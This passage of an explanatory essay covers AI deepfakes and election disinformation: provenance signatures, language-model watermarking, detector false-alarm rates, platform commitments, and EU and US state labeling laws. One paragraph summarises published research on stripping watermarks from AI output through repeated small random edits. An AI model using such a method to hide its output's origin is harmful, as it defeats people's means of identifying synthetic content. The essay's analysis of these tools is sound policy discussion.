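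Separate evidence suggests that losing local news is bad for democracy. Waldman cites studies that associate its decline with lower turnout, more polarization, less cross-party voting, more corruption and more government waste. These associations may not be causal, since a town that loses its newspaper may also be losing jobs and residents, which could cause some of the same problems. But the lack of a reporter could lead to corruption even if nobody believes a false story, because officials who expect nobody to read the contracts have less reason to be careful.

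The evidence that weak journalism also makes people easier to mislead is thinner. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is only a hint, because they measured knowledge of particular policies, not access to local news. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts fill people's feeds, some readers will turn back to professional outlets, while others will rely on celebrities and accounts with many followers. Turning back to professional outlets will be harder for readers in a town without a newspaper.

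## Provenance, detection and platform rules

None of Goudarzi's nine pieces on false information deals mainly with technical remedies for fakes, such as provenance records, watermarks and detection software. The Bulletin's arguments about those tools come from other writers. Two of her articles bear on who will make the rules for AI and social media.

On November 6, 2024, the day after the US presidential election, she published "Trump's potential impact on emerging and disruptive technologies". According to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the article features a range of experts discussing what the new administration would mean for AI, drones, and online misinformation and disinformation. The Bulletin also filed the article under AI regulation and Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), who had campaigned for Trump.

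The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced Sara Goudarzi's review of 2025 with a photograph of Trump laughing with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, at a White House dinner. The Bulletin wrote that Big Tech's integration with government had become "abundantly clear". This closeness matters for disinformation because companies such as Google and Meta both build AI image generators and run sites where people share the results. A government on good terms with these companies may be slow to make them label fakes.

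### Signed records

*Content provenance* is a verifiable record of a piece of media's origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of officials counting ballots. A camera that supports the standard computes a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one pixel. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. When an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a second signed record that lists the crop and refers to the first.

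A reader's software can then recompute the hash, which won't match the signed one if someone has altered the picture since it was last signed. The software also uses a public key to check the signature, and checks that the signer's certificate came from a trusted issuer.

Although the record is hard to forge, many platforms strip this kind of data from files when people upload them, and a screenshot is a new file with no record. The standard offers a partial fix, an invisible watermark that lets software look up a stored copy of the record.

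A larger problem is that most pictures never had a record. Someone making a fake can use a program that doesn't sign its output, and plenty of honest people have phones and cameras that don't sign either, so a viewer can conclude very little from a missing record. The standard is better at showing that a picture is genuine, which makes it more useful against the liar's dividend than against fakes. A politician will find it harder to dismiss a video with an unbroken chain of signatures from the camera to the newspaper. But many damaging recordings come from people who want to stay anonymous and may not want to attach details of their device.

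A picture with a valid signature can still be misleading. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image it had not taken. Someone can also put a false caption on a real, properly signed photograph without breaking the system.

### Reputation

A signature shows who vouches for a picture, so its value depends on whether people trust the signer. Shapiro and McIntyre address this in *What happens when seeing is no longer believing*, favoring "age-old approaches grounded in reputation" with help from modern technology. Their article is almost certainly one of those Goudarzi introduced in December 2025. It ran in the same issue, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter (2025) lists it between Ó hÉigeartaigh's article, which Goudarzi quotes in her introduction, and one by Trenton Ford on social media algorithms.

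Unlike detection, reputation doesn't become less effective as fakes improve. A newspaper that has been right for 50 years has something to lose by publishing a fake, however realistic. Reputation works less well for people who distrust the newspaper. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* makes this objection to technical remedies in general, arguing that they assume people will change their minds once they can verify what is authentic, but that many people ignore authenticity markers or distrust the institutions behind them.

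Signing images also requires an institution to do it. The closures that concern Goudarzi leave some towns with no newspaper to photograph the ballot count and sign the picture, which a better signature standard can't fix.

### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a signal that an AI company places in its system's output so that software can recognize it as AI-made. In a November 2023 Bulletin article, Sharadin (2023) argued that watermarks would not protect the public. He was responding to President Biden's order calling for watermarking and to promises by OpenAI, Google and Meta to build tools to recognize their own systems' output.

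Sharadin wrote that text has nowhere to put a watermark, and that there would never be a reliable automated way to tell whether a person or a leading model had written something. He pointed out that OpenAI released a detector for AI text in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because it was so inaccurate.

Sharadin was wrong that text has no room for a watermark. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from many candidates, and the pattern of choices can contain a watermark. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), published several months before his article, Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a method in which a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each choice, and the model is made more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but software that has the rule can detect the watermark by counting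 the green words.

For example, if half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked, because a person has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching that number by luck. Google DeepMind has since used a related method in its Gemini chatbot. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri and colleagues tested it on nearly 20 million responses and found that users liked the watermarked answers about as much as the others.

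Sharadin's broader conclusion has held up better. Rewriting a text weakens its watermark, and short factual answers leave few word choices in which to embed one. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues proved that, under fairly plausible assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without much loss of quality. The attacker makes small random changes, discarding any that make the text or picture worse, until the watermark is gone.

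Sharadin argued that anyone can remove a watermark from images or sound by photographing the screen or rerecording the audio. That is true of data attached to a file, but some watermarks in the pixels themselves can survive cropping, compression and screenshots. His stronger objection is that anyone can download an open model and run it without a watermark, so the absence of a watermark shows only that a picture did not come from certain companies' systems. He compared this to a country where homemade money must carry a label that comes off easily, so nobody can trust an unlabeled bill.

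Watermarks can still catch people who don't bother to remove them, probably including many who share AI pictures casually, but they are much less useful against an intelligence agency.

Sharadin proposed educating the public. He wanted AI companies to demonstrate how realistic their fakes could be, and teachers and officials to persuade people to trust only material from known, vetted sources. This advice is sensible for a shocking clip from an unknown account, but it has a drawback as a general habit, because people are already too skeptical of true news, according to the analysis of 40 countries that Simon and Altay cite. Repeated warnings that anything might be fake could also help a politician deny a real recording.

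### Detection and false alarms

*Detection* means judging from the content itself whether it is synthetic or altered. It doesn't require cooperation from whoever made the fake, so it is attractive where signatures and watermarks fail. But even when a detector is fairly accurate, most of the content it flags may be authentic.

A detector might catch 90% of fake images and wrongly flag 5% of real ones. If a platform used it to check 1,000,000 images, of which 1% were fake, it would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 real images. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged images would be fake.

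The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. Hany Farid, a prominent deepfake expert, puts the fake share of popular online content at about half, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The same detector would do far better in that world:

| Out of 1,000,000 images | If 1% are fake | If 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 9,000 | 450,000 |
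| Fakes missed | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 49,500 | 25,000 |
| Share of flagged images that are fake | 15% | 95% |

Farid's estimate is for popular content in general, and the share could be much lower among, say, photographs that newspapers receive on election night. Where fakes are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more fakes. In the 1% case, even if a detector caught every fake, still only 17% of the images it flagged would be fake. If it caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real images, about 90% of the images it flagged would be fake.

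Deepfake detectors often do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested them on fake and genuine media that circulated in 2024, collected from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of accuracy, the leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, but some fakes will always come from generators that a detector's makers had never seen.

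In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger hired an actor to help make new political deepfakes and found that ordinary viewers believed them about as often as the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. When the researchers asked people to tell real videos from fake ones, many mistook a real video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. This is a form of the liar's dividend in which viewers dismissed real evidence before any politician had denied it.

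### What the platforms promised

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an agreement at a security conference in Munich about deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop tools such as watermarks and provenance records, to look for deceptive election deepfakes on their services, and to respond to those they found. The agreement set no penalties and let each company decide what response was appropriate.

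A few weeks before the companies made these promises, Fortune (2023) reported that their older safeguards against false election claims were eroding. At the time, 57% of Republicans believed Biden had not been legitimately elected. After the vote, Philstar's *Misinformation fears mount over second Trump term* (2024) described a retreat from content moderation across social media, as misinformation researchers faced threats and attacks from conservative lawmakers. It also reported that Musk had amplified misinformation on X instead of curbing it.

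Meta made the clearest retreat in January 2025, when it announced it would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with a system like the one on X, in which users write corrections, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This guards against bias, but those people may take a long time to agree on a claim that divides the parties, or may never agree.

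Meta did not strictly break the Munich agreement, which covered AI fakes in 2024 and not fact-checking in general. The distinction may not matter much to voters. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fake sex, corruption or prejudice scandals about an innocent politician. The fake videos badly damaged the politician's reputation and changed how people intended to vote, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact checks reduced the harm.

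This result seems to conflict with Barari and colleagues' finding that video was no more believable than text. But both could be right, because people may dislike a politician after watching an ugly scene even if they aren't sure it happened. Dan also found that videos made with older editing methods did as much damage as deepfakes. A platform that labels AI content but stops fact-checking will therefore miss these fakes, which are just as harmful and, on the evidence from 2024, more common.

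Ford, in the article listed beside Shapiro and McIntyre's, thinks labels and fact checks don't address the underlying problem, which he attributes to algorithms that sort people into categories and reward whatever holds their attention. If he is right, a platform could fact-check every post and still divide its users.

### Labeling rules in the European Union

The European Union now makes some of this labeling compulsory. Since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to label it visibly as artificial. Companies that supply new AI generators must also mark their output in a form that software can read. Suppliers of older systems had until December 2 to comply, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026).

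The law lets companies choose how to mark content, such as with watermarks or attached data. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. Tools that only assist with ordinary editing are exempt from the marking rule. A company that breaks these transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

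AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a visible label, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organization takes responsibility for publishing it. iMagazine notes that the supplier must still mark the text in a form software can read. The exception for reviewed text resembles Shapiro and McIntyre's approach, because it allows an accountable publisher in place of a label.

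It is too early to know how well companies are complying. The people most likely to interfere in an election are also the least likely to obey, since a propagandist outside Europe can use an open model and ignore the rules. The marking rule will do more to identify ordinary AI content in people's feeds than to identify election propaganda.

### State laws and free speech

More than two dozen US states have passed laws on political deepfakes, and courts have begun to consider whether these laws violate the First Amendment. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law at the request of a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad.

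In September 2026 another federal judge, Susan Watters, found that a Montana law was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law requires a disclaimer on political ads with AI-generated content that run in the 60 days before an election and depict a candidate or party with the intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". Truthful attack ads are also meant to injure a reputation, so a campaign that used AI to illustrate an opponent's real voting record would apparently need the disclaimer. Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against the former lawmaker and the political committee that had sued, but it remains in force for everyone else.

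X is challenging Minnesota's election deepfake law. The state's attorney general has asked a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that X hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. If the judge agrees, the law could stand without a ruling on whether it is constitutional.

Minnesota has had more success so far with a ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualized images of real people. Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal judge to block the ban, but he refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. An appeals court is now reviewing the law, according to Kosseff's *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026). Such images harm an identifiable person and contribute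 little to public debate. A fake video of a candidate may also harm a person, but it can be satire, and voters have a strong interest in hearing criticism of candidates.

Part of the free-speech objection to banning deceptive political videos is that the officials who enforce the ban belong to parties and may want to win the next election themselves. Requiring a disclaimer is milder, but it can still ruin a joke or make a fair criticism look dishonest.

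Supporters of rules can reply that a fake may leave no time for open debate. Sharadin imagined a false recording of a presidential candidate using a racial slur, released just before a vote that fewer than 100,000 people in a few states would decide. Journalists might expose it only after the polls had closed. However, the law may be no faster. Badgi (2026) finds in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* that governments are struggling to separate political expression from deception and to enforce their rules before a fake reaches voters.

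Narrower laws avoid some of these difficulties. The $6 million fine for the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire was based on rules against falsifying caller ID, which apply whether or not the voice is real. States can also ban lies about when, where or how to vote, which satirists rarely need to tell. But such a ban would not have covered the Slovak recording, which was about a candidate's conduct and contained no false claims about how to cast a ballot.
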